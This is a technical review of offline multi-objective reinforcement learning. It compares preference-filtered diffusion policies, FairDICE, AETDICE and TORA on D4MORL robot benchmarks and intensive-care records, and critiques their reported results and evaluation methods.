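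A small example shows why the returns converge. Suppose that in some state half the recordings show a sprinter's action of 0.9 and half show an energy saver's action of 0.1. For each unit increase in the action, the critic's estimate rises by 0.2 for a user who wants speed and falls by 0.2 for one who wants to save energy. With $\kappa=1$, the loss is lowest at 0.6 for the first user and 0.4 for the second, although no recorded robot took either action. If each actor learned only from the matching half, the loss would be lowest at 1.0 and 0.0.

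Weaker imitation would also separate the two users in this example, since $\kappa=0.25$ gives 0.9 and 0.1. In the real test, weaker imitation didn't help, and in some runs the value estimates diverged. An actor that is only weakly constrained to stay near the data can choose actions whose value the critic overestimates.

### Inferring the missing preferences

The paper's method assumes that the behaviour preferences are unknown and estimates the preference $\hat\omega_\tau$ for each trajectory $\tau$ as the objectives' shares of its total return. This estimate is almost certain to succeed on D4MORL, because Zhu and colleagues matched weights to their reference policies in the same way. The results below therefore don't show whether it would work for people, whose returns also depend on their skill and on the units of measurement.

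For a target preference $\omega$, the filter keeps the trajectories

$$\mathcal{D}(\omega)=\Big\{\tau:\;1-\frac{\omega\cdot\hat\omega_\tau}{\lVert\omega\rVert\,\lVert\hat\omega_\tau\rVert}\le 2\theta\Big\}.$$

At $\theta=1$ it keeps everything, and at $\theta=0$ it keeps only exact matches. The experiments use only these two settings. In practice, the algorithm first picks a recorded step and then a preference compatible with that step's trajectory, so $\theta=0$ discards no data, and each trajectory trains the policy for its own estimated preference.

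A single network then learns for all preferences. Its critic outputs a vector with one value per objective, and critic and actor minimise

$$L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'',\omega)-Q(s,a,\omega)\rVert^2\big],$$

$$L_{\text{actor}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\omega^\top Q(s,a',\omega)\big]+\kappa L_{\text{bc}},$$

where $r$ is the reward vector, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $a'$ and $a''$ are the actor's choices in the current state $s$ and the next state $s'$. The imitation loss $L_{\text{bc}}$ comes in three forms:

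- **Squared error**, as in TD3+BC.
- **A variational autoencoder**, which compresses an action into a short random code $z$ and reconstructs it. Its loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(a\mid s,z)]+D_{\text{KL}}(q(z\mid s,a)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I))$, where $q$ is the encoder and $p$ the decoder. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign.)
- **A diffusion model** that generates actions directly, without planning future states. As in MODULI, its loss is the squared error in predicting the added noise, but here the noise is added to a single recorded action.

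The last two can represent several distinct actions in the same state, so they need not average conflicting demonstrations. In the test with extreme preferences, both did better than squared error without any filter, and diffusion did best.

The filter treats the weights as shares of the return, while the actor maximises a weighted sum. These two interpretations of the weights can conflict, so imitation and the critic may push the actor towards different behaviour.

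### Results without preference labels

MODT(P) and MORvS(P) train with the true labels. The last four columns are for methods that don't use them. MO-CQL is a multi-objective form of conservative Q-learning.

| Hypervolume | Behaviour policy | MODT(P) | MORvS(P) | MO-CQL | Squared error | Autoencoder | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, amateur (×10⁶) | 5.61 | 5.63 | 5.81 | 6.28 | 5.49 | 5.48 | 6.15 |
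| HalfCheetah, amateur (×10⁶) | 5.68 | 5.63 | 5.74 | 5.59 | 5.75 | 5.74 | 5.72 |
| Hopper, amateur (×10⁷) | 1.97 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.84 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Swimmer, amateur (×10⁴) | 2.11 | 0.61 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 3.02 | 3.14 | 3.11 |
| Walker2d, amateur (×10⁶) | 4.99 | 3.17 | 4.93 | 4.15 | 4.99 | 4.94 | 4.97 |
| Ant, expert (×10⁶) | 6.32 | 5.89 | 6.08 | 6.12 | 5.75 | 5.72 | 6.16 |
| HalfCheetah, expert (×10⁶) | 5.79 | 5.65 | 5.75 | 5.65 | 5.76 | 5.75 | 5.76 |
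| Hopper, expert (×10⁷) | 2.09 | 1.79 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.98 | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| Swimmer, expert (×10⁴) | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.19 |
| Walker2d, expert (×10⁶) | 5.21 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 2.55 | 4.91 | 4.93 | 4.98 |

On amateur data, the diffusion version beats MORvS(P) by 6% on Ant, 11% on Swimmer and 12% on Hopper, and is within 1% of it on the other two robots. MO-CQL has the highest hypervolume on amateur Ant, although the paper claims the best hypervolume on every amateur dataset for diffusion. On expert data, diffusion and MORvS(P) are close except on Hopper, where diffusion scores 15% lower. The appendix lists diffusion on expert Hopper at 1.46 instead of 1.67, apparently with the same settings, so results on that robot vary a good deal.

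Part of the advantage on amateur data comes from baseline scores that are lower than originally reported. Zhu and colleagues reported 6.07 for MORvS(P) on Ant and 1.76 on Hopper, and those scores would reduce the leads to 1% and 7%. The new tests average five episodes at each of 101 weight settings, far fewer than in the original protocol. The paper calls the resulting discrepancies minor, but MODT(P) drops from 1.67 to 0.61 on amateur Swimmer.

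Filtering matters most with squared error. Without it, that version loses between 15% and 75% of its hypervolume across the ten datasets. Its sparsity improves on all ten, a sign that the fronts have shrunk to a few similar compromises. With diffusion the filter helps on all the expert datasets, but on amateur data four of the five robots do slightly better without it. (The appendix text gives the reverse for amateur data, contrary to its own table.)

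The filter also raises MO-CQL's score on seven of the ten datasets, and on expert Walker2d the score rises from 2.55 to 4.54. MO-CQL has no imitation term, but its conservative penalty raises the estimated value of recorded actions relative to others. Without the filter, the penalty does this regardless of the requested preference, so demonstrations that don't match that preference can worsen its policy too.

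### Returns at the requested weights

The paper also reports the average weighted return at the weights each user requests. It calls this expected utility, but the formula doesn't take a maximum over the policy set, so it penalises a policy that delivers the wrong trade-off. On two robots, these scores look very different from the hypervolumes.

| | Hypervolume, MORvS(P) | Hypervolume, diffusion | Utility, MORvS(P) | Utility, diffusion |
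|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, amateur | 1.68 | 1.88 | 1,400 | 4,060 |
| Hopper, expert | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1,640 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d, amateur | 4.93 | 4.97 | 1,710 | 2,010 |
| Walker2d, expert | 5.05 | 4.98 | 1,610 | 1,860 |

On expert Hopper, MORvS(P) has the better hypervolume, but the diffusion policy's utility, which is return weighted by users' own preferences, is 57% higher. On amateur Hopper, the diffusion policy's utility is nearly three times as high. The researchers explain that MORvS(P) and MODT(P) often perform badly at preferences outside the training range, which hypervolume doesn't reflect.

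The Hopper result exaggerates the effect, since only about 25 of the 101 weight settings fall within the range recorded in its data. At the others, MORvS(P) also has to follow a target return extrapolated from a straight line. When all the weight is on running, the jumping target is probably near zero, and no competent Hopper in the data had a jumping return that low. On the other three robots, the difference in utility ranges from 6% in favour of MORvS(P) to 21% in favour of diffusion.

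### Trials at deployment

The best strength of imitation depends on the preference, so the method lets the user set it. It adds imitation as an extra objective with its own weight $\omega_{\text{bc}}$, and the network's preference input becomes

$$\hat\omega=\big((1-\omega_{\text{bc}})\,\omega,\;\omega_{\text{bc}}\big).$$

Training covers values of $\omega_{\text{bc}}$ from 0.2 to 1. At deployment, the algorithm draws values from a bell curve, runs the policy with them, and moves the curve towards values that gave a higher weighted return. It updates the curve three times, using ten trajectories each time.

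The reported results are therefore not purely offline. Adapting to each requested preference takes 30 simulator trajectories, or 3,030 for all 101 preferences tested. MODT(P) and MORvS(P) get no simulator trajectories. The adaptation also maximises the same weighted return that the utility score measures, which favours the new method on that score.

The trials make only a modest difference to hypervolume. With a fixed imitation weight, the diffusion version's score falls from 1.88 to 1.82 on amateur Hopper and from 4.97 to 4.88 on Walker2d, and stays within 1% of its adapted score on the other robots. The researchers don't say how they chose the fixed weight. When they compared the best weight with the amount of data at each preference, more data went with stronger imitation on some datasets and weaker imitation on others, so a user without a simulator would have no simple rule for setting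 the weight.

### Learning other trade-offs from one preference

To test data with a single preference, the researchers built MOSB from D4RL, a widely used collection of single-objective recordings. They kept the states and actions for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and calculated new rewards for speed and energy saving at every step. In D4MORL, Hopper's objectives are running and jumping instead. MOSB's datasets have 0.2 to 2 million steps each, while a D4MORL dataset has about 25 million. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from the recordings made while such a policy was learning, and "medium-expert" from a partly trained policy and an expert.

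| Hypervolume (×10⁷) | Recorded front | MORvS(P) | MO-CQL | Squared error | Autoencoder | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 1.21 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.93 | 3.08 | 3.25 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1.22 | 0.53 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 3.39 | 3.18 | 3.56 |
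| Hopper, medium | 1.19 | 0.52 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.88 | 3.83 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

The diffusion version beats both the recorded front and MORvS(P) on all nine datasets. On medium HalfCheetah, its hypervolume is 2.7 times that of the recorded front. In the plots for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the recordings cluster at high speed returns, with few at high energy returns. The learned front extends towards both objectives, so it recovers many energy-saving trade-offs that were scarce in the data. The paper doesn't report utility on MOSB, so it is unknown how well these policies follow the requested weights.

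A critic can learn about other trade-offs because the data include a separate reward for each objective. Suppose a robot that always runs for speed takes a gentler action at one step. That step has a higher energy reward and a lower speed reward, and the critic can use both to value the action for a user who wants to save energy. The policy can then choose gentle actions at every step. This helps less if the other objective requires states the robot never visited. Saving energy is a fairly easy case because it directly penalises large actions. MOSB doesn't test an objective such as jumping on data from a running robot.

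MORvS(P), by contrast, needs examples of returns close to the requested ones. If nearly all trajectories have a high speed return and a modest energy return, it has nothing to imitate when the target has the opposite balance. More accurate preference labels could not supply the missing behaviour, although the paper attributes the poor results of MORvS(P) and BC(P) to its use of estimated preferences in place of the accurate labels they need. On medium-expert data, which has better recordings, MORvS(P) does beat the recorded front on all three robots, and on Hopper it is within about 1% of diffusion.

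Value estimates alone aren't enough either. MO-CQL beats MORvS(P) on four datasets, loses on four and ties on one. The squared-error version, which collapsed on unfiltered D4MORL data, beats MORvS(P) on eight of the nine MOSB datasets without the filter. This supports the account of preference-inconsistent demonstrations, because data recorded under one preference contains little conflict for the policy to average out. It also means MOSB doesn't test the preference estimates. With $\theta=0$, the policy would have trained only for the narrow range of preferences in the data, so the researchers used $\theta=1$. They also used deployment trials here.

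### Demonstrations instead of weights

Preferences have to be inferred when the data is unlabelled or when users don't know their own weights. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) proposes an algorithm that infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) fits the weights to a human demonstration by gradient descent from several starting points, assuming that the person's preference is linear and constant over time.

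Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine such inference with offline policies trained on D4MORL. Their team includes three of the four researchers behind the filtering method. The user supplies a few steps of the desired behaviour, and the framework looks for the weights at which an already trained policy would behave that way. It scores candidate weights $\omega$ by

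$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\omega)-\delta\,\big\lVert Q(s_i,a_i,\omega)-r_i-\gamma V(s'_i,\omega)\big\rVert^2\Big]+\frac{\log P(\omega\mid\mathcal{D})}{M},$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrated steps, $V$ the estimated value of a state and $\delta$ a small constant. The first term is high if the policy would choose the demonstrated actions at those weights. The second penalises weights at which the critic's predictions don't fit the demonstrated rewards, and the last favours weights that are common in the training data. The method fits a bell curve to the scores with 1,000 gradient updates and uses its centre as the inferred preference. For MORvS(P), which has no critic, it drops the second term.

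By default, each demonstration consists of 128 steps drawn at random from the two expert trajectories whose preference labels are closest to the target. Lin and colleagues tested targets at intervals of 0.01 across each robot's achievable range and plotted the inferred preferences against the real ones. The two agree closely, especially for the value-based diffusion policy, though the paper gives no numerical error. Average utility and hypervolume are about as good as when the policies receive the true weights. With only 16 steps per demonstration, performance falls but the policies remain diverse.

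Two simpler approaches did worse. Fine-tuning a cloned policy on the demonstrations barely changed its behaviour, whatever the target. A transformer that received the demonstration as a prompt also produced a narrow front.

The agreement between inferred and real preferences is indirect evidence that the policies follow their weights. If a policy had learned the weights backwards, inference would return the reversed weights, because those would make the policy act like the demonstrator. The user would still get the right behaviour, but the plot of inferred against real preferences would slope downward.

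This test is purely offline at deployment, because Lin and colleagues removed the trials that set the imitation weight. It doesn't cover unlabelled training data, because the policies train on D4MORL's preference labels, and the "real" preferences in the comparison are those same labels. The demonstrators are also experts from the ensemble that produced the training data, even for policies trained on amateur data. A person's clumsy demonstration would be harder to interpret, because its returns might reflect a lack of skill more than a preference.

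Lin and colleagues extend the framework to safety limits by treating each cost as another objective. To be cautious, they set each cost's weight above the inferred average, usually by about half a standard deviation. The value-based policy mostly stayed within the limits on their safety tasks. The MORvS(P) version did poorly, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting achievable target returns from data with many bad trajectories.

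### Intensive-care records

Hospital records don't include clinicians' preference weights, and nobody can test a new treatment policy on patients just to trace a Pareto front. In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) trained policies on MIMIC-IV, a database of electronic health records, with two objectives, survival and a shorter hospital stay.

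Bansal and Sharma compared three multi-objective methods with three single-objective baselines. The first multi-objective method was a decision transformer, adapted from Zhu and colleagues' design to handle stays of different lengths. The other two were versions of conservative Pareto Q-learning. One appends the preference weights to its input, and the other, an adaptive version, uses them to adjust the network's internal signals. The baselines were behaviour cloning and two value-based methods, conservative Q-learning and a double deep Q-network. They say they trained the baselines with equal weights on both objectives.

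Without a simulator, they had to estimate each policy's return from the records. Weighted importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. In simplified form,

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_n\rho_n G_n}{\sum_n\rho_n},\qquad \rho_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $G_n$ is patient $n$'s return and $\pi_b$ the clinicians' policy. Fitted Q evaluation instead trains a network to predict the return of following the new policy, and averages its predictions over the patients' initial states.

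The table shows estimates with none, half and all of the weight on survival. The numbers in brackets are the full widths of the confidence intervals. For fitted Q evaluation, every width is 0.003 or less.

| Weight on survival | Importance sampling: 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Fitted Q: 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.881 (0.270) | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
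| Pareto Q-learning, appended weights | 0.911 (0.038) | 0.714 (0.467) | 0.707 (0.918) | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
| Pareto Q-learning, adaptive | 0.912 (0.007) | 0.874 (0.387) | 0.760 (0.889) | 0.342 | 0.255 | 0.325 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.904 (0.005) | 0.475 (0.393) | 0.045 (0.824) | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.883 (0.022) | 0.883 (0.006) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
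| Double deep Q-network | 0.664 (0.002) | 0.664 (0.032) | 0.664 (0.002) | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.574 |

The transformer has the highest fitted-Q estimate at seven of the eleven weight settings and the highest importance-sampling estimate at five. Bansal and Sharma conclude that it can learn a diverse range of policies along the Pareto front, but the estimates don't establish this.

The two estimators give different results on whether the transformer would help patients survive. With all the weight on survival, its importance-sampling estimate is twenty times that of behaviour cloning, which imitates the clinicians, but the two have equal estimates under fitted Q evaluation. The Pareto Q-learning methods have some of the highest importance-sampling estimates at low survival weights, but the lowest fitted-Q estimates at every weight.

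Some of the importance-sampling results also look odd. The baselines ignore the requested weights, so each has one fixed pair of returns, and its weighted return should change linearly with the weights. Behaviour cloning's does, but conservative Q-learning's stays at exactly 0.883 throughout. This is possible only if its estimated returns for survival and length of stay are equal, and they differ under fitted Q evaluation.

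The scores are also weighted sums, with no separate returns for survival and length of stay, so we can't compute a hypervolume or see whether patients' survival improves as its weight rises. We can still check the transformer for consistency. At a survival weight of 0.1, its fitted-Q estimate is 0.643. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of its two parts, so the policy must score at least 0.643 on one objective. But a user who cares only about length of stay gets 0.588, and one who cares only about survival gets 0.529. If the estimates are right, at least one of these users would do better by entering a survival weight of 0.1 instead of their own.

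### Fronts estimated from records

A simulated robot's return can be measured directly, and running more episodes makes the measurement more precise. Estimating return from records requires assumptions that may be impossible to check from the same records.

Importance sampling weights each patient by a product of probability ratios, one for each decision. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the clinicians to take each of 20 recorded actions, that patient counts about 3,300 times as much as one whose weight is 1. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that this makes the effective sample much smaller than the dataset. For a stroke registry with 129,000 patients, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 0.21%, too small for the method to be usable. A deterministic policy makes the problem worse, because any patient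 whose treatment differed from the policy's choices gets a weight of zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four estimators of this kind on sepsis records and judged all of them unreliable.

The ratios also require the clinicians' policy, which analysts have to estimate from the same records. Even a correct estimate could give absurd results. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a policy that never treats critical patients. Clinicians almost always treat such patients, so those who died get weights close to zero, and the policy's estimated value is too high.

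Fitted Q evaluation avoids the ratios but relies on a network's predictions for treatments that may be rare in the data. The narrow intervals in the MIMIC-IV study probably reflect variation between patients but not error in the network itself. Unrecorded differences between patients can also bias the estimates, for instance if doctors give a drug mainly to people who look sicker than their charts suggest. In the stroke study, fitted Q evaluation at first indicated a small but statistically significant improvement over current care, which the researchers attribute to this kind of confounding. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes a similar case in sepsis treatment, where a learned policy's apparent advantage over clinicians came partly from the evaluation procedure.

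These errors do more damage to a front than to a single policy. The policies at the ends of the front depart furthest from ordinary practice, so they have the fewest comparable patients. Discarding dominated solutions also adds bias, because a policy is more likely to be kept if its return was overestimated. On simulated robots this bias is small because the returns are accurate to within about a percent. In the MIMIC-IV estimates for survival, several intervals are wider than the differences between the methods, and a front drawn from them could consist largely of the policies whose returns were most overestimated by chance.

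## Offline methods that do not train on linear preference weights

Some trade-offs on a Pareto front are not optimal under any linear preference weights, however good the data. Three recent offline methods train without weights from either the user or the dataset. FairDICE and AETDICE replace the weighted sum with another objective, and each finds a single trade-off. TORA takes weights only at test time and covers a front. So far there is little evidence that any of them recovers more of the front than preference-conditioned policies do.

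### Trade-offs that no weights select

Suppose three policies earn returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another. With a weight of $\omega$ on the first objective and $1-\omega$ on the second, they score $10\omega$, $10(1-\omega)$ and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the third policy is not the best under any weight.

Flipping a coin between the extremes gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. This is acceptable if the system runs many times and only the totals matter, as they might for a delivery fleet's yearly speed and fuel use. It is not acceptable if every run has to be balanced, as in medicine, where a patient who receives one extreme treatment doesn't benefit when the next patient receives the opposite one.

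*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with three policies whose returns are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Its users value the sum of the logarithms of the two returns, which ranks outcomes by the product of the returns. A coin flip between the first and third policies has average returns of (5, 5), with a product of 25, but each run has a product of only 9. The middle policy has a product of 16 in every run. The coin flip is therefore best for users who average the returns before applying the logarithm, and the middle policy is best for users who judge each run separately.

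This limit doesn't automatically apply to a policy that imitates the D4MORL data. The labels in D4MORL are shares of the return, so a policy earning (4, 4) would be labelled (0.5, 0.5). A network that imitates it would earn (4, 4) when a user enters equal weights, even though either extreme has a higher weighted return, because imitation doesn't compare weighted returns. Methods such as CQL(P), which maximise a weighted value estimate, are subject to the limit except where a penalty keeps them close to the data.

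The limit could still come from the offline data. PGMORL, which produced D4MORL's experts, trains each policy on a weighted sum of the objectives, which pushes it away from points like (4, 4). Its archive would keep a policy at such a point only if training happened to produce one and no other policy dominated it. This may matter little on D4MORL, because any point on a front that bulges outwards is the best choice for some weights.

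### How FairDICE finds its own weights

FairDICE maximises a measure of welfare instead of a weighted sum:

$$\max_\pi\sum_i u\big(J_i(\pi)\big),\qquad u(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}&\alpha\neq1\\[4pt]\log x&\alpha=1,\end{cases}$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return on objective $i$. At $\alpha=0$ this is the total return, and at $\alpha=1$ it is Nash social welfare, the sum of the logarithms. As $\alpha$ grows, the worst objective matters more and more. The user chooses $\alpha$, and the dataset needs no preference labels.

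To learn from recordings, FairDICE estimates how often a better policy would visit each recorded state and action. Let $d_D(s,a)$ be the share of the data with state $s$ and action $a$, and $d(s,a)$ the corresponding share for the new policy. Their ratio, $w=d/d_D$, is the correction that FairDICE learns. It solves

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_i u(k_i)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{d_D}\big[f(w)\big],\qquad k_i=\mathbb{E}_{d_D}\big[w\,r_i\big],$$

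where $\mathbb{E}_{d_D}$ is an average over the data, with the constraint that some policy could actually produce the new shares. The function $f$ penalises ratios other than 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy to the data.

The weights come from the constraints on the returns. Each constraint has a multiplier $\mu_i$, which at the solution equals $u'(k_i)$. For Nash welfare this is $1/k_i$, so an objective with a low return gets a high weight. A second multiplier, $\nu(s)$, acts as an estimate of the value of a state. Together they determine the correction

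$$w(s,a)=\max\!\left(0,\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i\mu_i r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)}{\beta}\right)\right).$$

Training adjusts $\mu$ and $\nu$ together. On the robots, a policy network then clones the recorded actions, each weighted by $w$.

In an example with a single decision, three actions have returns (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the recorded agent chose (4, 4) 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. With Nash welfare, $f(x)=\frac12(x-1)^2$ and $\beta=1$, each objective ends up with an expected return of 4.27 and a weight of 0.23. The new policy chooses (10, 0) and (0, 10) 1.37 times as often as the recorded agent did, or 27% of the time in total. That total rises to 86% with $\beta=0.1$, and with $\beta=0.01$ the policy never chooses (4, 4).

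FairDICE ranks the coin flip above (4, 4) because it applies the logarithm to average returns. *FairDICE* also proves that a linear method with the same data penalty and the weights $\mu$ would find the same policy. This result depends on the penalty. In the paper's counterexample, two actions earn (1, 4) and (3, 1), and without a penalty the fairest policy takes the first action 58% of the time. At the corresponding weights of about (0.545, 0.364), both actions score 2.0, so the weights alone do not determine the mixture.

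A sweep over linear weights could thus find FairDICE's policy, but it would require training one policy per weight setting. FairDICE avoids the sweep by learning one extra number per objective. It returns one point on the front, and finding another requires changing the welfare function and training again.

### A coding error in the robot experiments

FairDICE learned from 300 trajectories of random movement in a small grid world with three goals, each a separate objective. Jain's index, $(\sum_i R_i)^2/(n\sum_i R_i^2)$, measures fairness and is 1 when all $n$ returns are equal. FairDICE scored 0.996, compared with 0.500 for a policy that maximised total return. FairDICE's total return was only slightly lower, at 0.082 against 0.086.

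The FairDICE paper compares its method on D4MORL with three preference-conditioned policies, BC(P), MODT(P) and MORvS(P). On the two-objective robots, the conditioned policies were run at 30 weight settings to find the highest Nash welfare. In the paper's plots, FairDICE is competitive with or better than the best setting, and its returns lie on the front that the conditioned policies form.

These results don't come from the method described. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that the code for continuous actions multiplied each action's log-probability by every correction instead of only its own. If two actions have corrections of 0.5 and 1.5, each ends up with a total weight of 2, so the corrections have no effect. FairDICE's developers confirmed the error. The robot policies were plain behaviour cloning with no preference input, and $\beta$ had no statistically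 significant effect on any of the twelve datasets.

The mistake showed that on D4MORL, one cloned policy that ignores preferences can match the conditioned policies at a balanced trade-off, even on some amateur data. Adema and colleagues suggest that experts with intermediate preferences behave similarly enough for a network to copy their average. They also note that Zhu and colleagues' cloning baseline lacked two training techniques, a gradually decreasing learning rate and orthogonal initial weights. Poor training may therefore explain part of BC(P)'s weakness in the original benchmark.

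Their tests also support the idea that networks average out the noise in amateur recordings. The cloned policy outperformed its amateur data when it used the mean of its predicted action distribution, but did much worse when it sampled from that distribution.

With the error corrected, FairDICE was about as good as cloning on most datasets and clearly better on expert HalfCheetah. Most values of $\beta$ made it worse than cloning, and the best value varied between datasets with no obvious pattern. Adema and colleagues selected $\beta$ with simulator runs, which someone with only recorded data couldn't do. They used five training seeds for selection and reported results on five others.

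FairDICE also depends on balanced data. When 80% of the goal visits in the grid-world data were to one goal, Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. In a test with 100 objectives, FairDICE learned a fairly balanced policy from random behaviour but not from data collected by a biased policy.

In the replication, results on D4MORL's clustered preference distributions differed very little from those on uniform data. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a method designed to find a balanced compromise loses little when the data omit extreme preferences.

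### AETDICE and judging each run separately

Kim and colleagues, who include all four of FairDICE's developers, generalise the objective to

$$J(\pi)=G\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[F(R(\tau))]\big),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return vector of one run. The function $F$ scores each run, and $G$ combines the averages of those scores. If both are linear, this is the usual weighted sum. FairDICE corresponds to a linear $F$ and a concave $G$. With a logarithmic $F$ and a linear $G$, the objective favours the middle policy in the earlier example, which neither linear weights nor FairDICE's objective would select without a penalty for leaving the data.

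A nonlinear $F$ makes the best action depend on the rewards so far. Suppose the robot has already earned (2, 0) before choosing among (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The final returns would be (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so the third action is now the best. AETDICE therefore adds the accumulated reward $R^{\text{acc}}_t$ and the time step to the state. It also replaces each reward with the change it makes to $F$:

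$$\tilde r_t=F(R^{\text{acc}}_t+r_t)-F(R^{\text{acc}}_t).$$

The new reward for the first step is $F(r_0)$. The new rewards add up to $F(R(\tau))$ over the run, so AETDICE can apply FairDICE's correction to the enlarged state.

In a simulated taxi task with two groups of passengers, a policy optimized for the returns of each individual episode served both groups every time, while a policy optimized only for average returns across episodes served one group per episode, switching between them at random.

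On D4MORL, Kim and colleagues trained on the expert and amateur datasets with uniform weights. They compared AETDICE with FairDICE, the value-based method ESR-IQL, and separate policies for three fixed linear weightings. They did not compare it with any preference-conditioned policy. One test used $F(x)=\exp(x/50)$, which rewards specialising within a run, and a logarithmic $G$, which rewards balance across runs. The scores below are values of that objective, averaged over five seeds.

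| Dataset | Best fixed linear weights | FairDICE | Best ESR-IQL | AETDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, expert | 13.05 | 13.04 | 12.96 | 13.69 |
| Walker2d, expert | 13.76 | 13.78 | 13.21 | 13.87 |
| Walker2d, amateur | 14.01 | 13.17 | 13.20 | 14.37 |

The scores are sums of logarithms, so the lead of 0.64 on Ant means the product of the two expected utilities is 1.9 times as large. On expert Walker2d, the lead is much smaller than AETDICE's standard deviation of 0.78. The Ant policy ran in one direction in 67% of episodes and in the perpendicular direction in the rest, whereas equal linear weights made the robot run diagonally. The diagonal policy would be better for a user who wants balance in every run.

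Another test rewarded speed relative to energy use. In Walker2d, the agent often fell when the objective emphasized saving energy too much, since falling ends the episode and stops further energy use. Adding a second utility for staying upright prevented this.

Like FairDICE, AETDICE finds one policy per objective and doesn't cover a front. It needs broader data than FairDICE because its derivation assumes that the recordings include every reachable combination of state, accumulated reward, time step and action. Each additional reward objective adds a dimension to the accumulated reward. Kim and colleagues also note that recordings made for many preferences are often poor examples for the chosen objective, so the policy has to move further from the data.

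### TORA's weights at test time

In their AAAI paper *TORA* (Train Once, Realign Anytime), Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) object to training on preference weights. They argue that policies overfit to the training preferences, that adding an objective requires retraining, and that people can't reliably put numbers on the preferences behind their past behaviour. The last objection is weaker for D4MORL, because its preference labels come from returns.

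Their method works as follows.

1. A diffusion planner learns to generate sequences of states from the whole dataset, with no preference input.
2. For each objective, pairs of recorded segments receive a label for which one earned more reward. In HalfCheetah's case, one set of labels marks the faster segment and another the more energy-efficient one.
3. A separate copy of the planner trains on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models that makes preferred examples more likely without moving too far from the original model.
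4. At test time, the user's weights combine the copies' noise predictions, $\epsilon=\sum_i\omega_i\epsilon_i$. An inverse dynamics model then converts the planned states into actions.

The justification is that the best distribution of trajectories under a weighted reward, with a penalty for leaving the data, has the form

$$p^*(\tau)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\sum_i\omega_iR_i(\tau)\Big),$$

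where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original planner's distribution. The gradient of $\log p^*$ is the weighted sum of the gradients for the separate objectives. This holds for finished trajectories but not, in general, for the partly noisy ones that the planner combines, so the method is an approximation.

TORA still has the limit of linear weights. If the middle action makes up 80% of the recordings for the single decision above, equal weights and $\beta=1$ would give that action a 60% share, while lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would reduce its share to almost zero.

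Li and colleagues tested TORA on expert data for four robots, at 501 weight settings. They compared it numerically with those of Zhu and colleagues' baselines that take no preference inputs. The table also includes the published scores of two preference-conditioned policies.

| Hypervolume, expert data | Behaviour policy | Best baseline without weights | MORvS(P) | MODULI | TORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
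| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.32 | 5.52 | 6.41 | 6.39 | 6.21 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.79 | 5.59 | 5.78 | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.17 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 5.21 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.20 | 5.16 |

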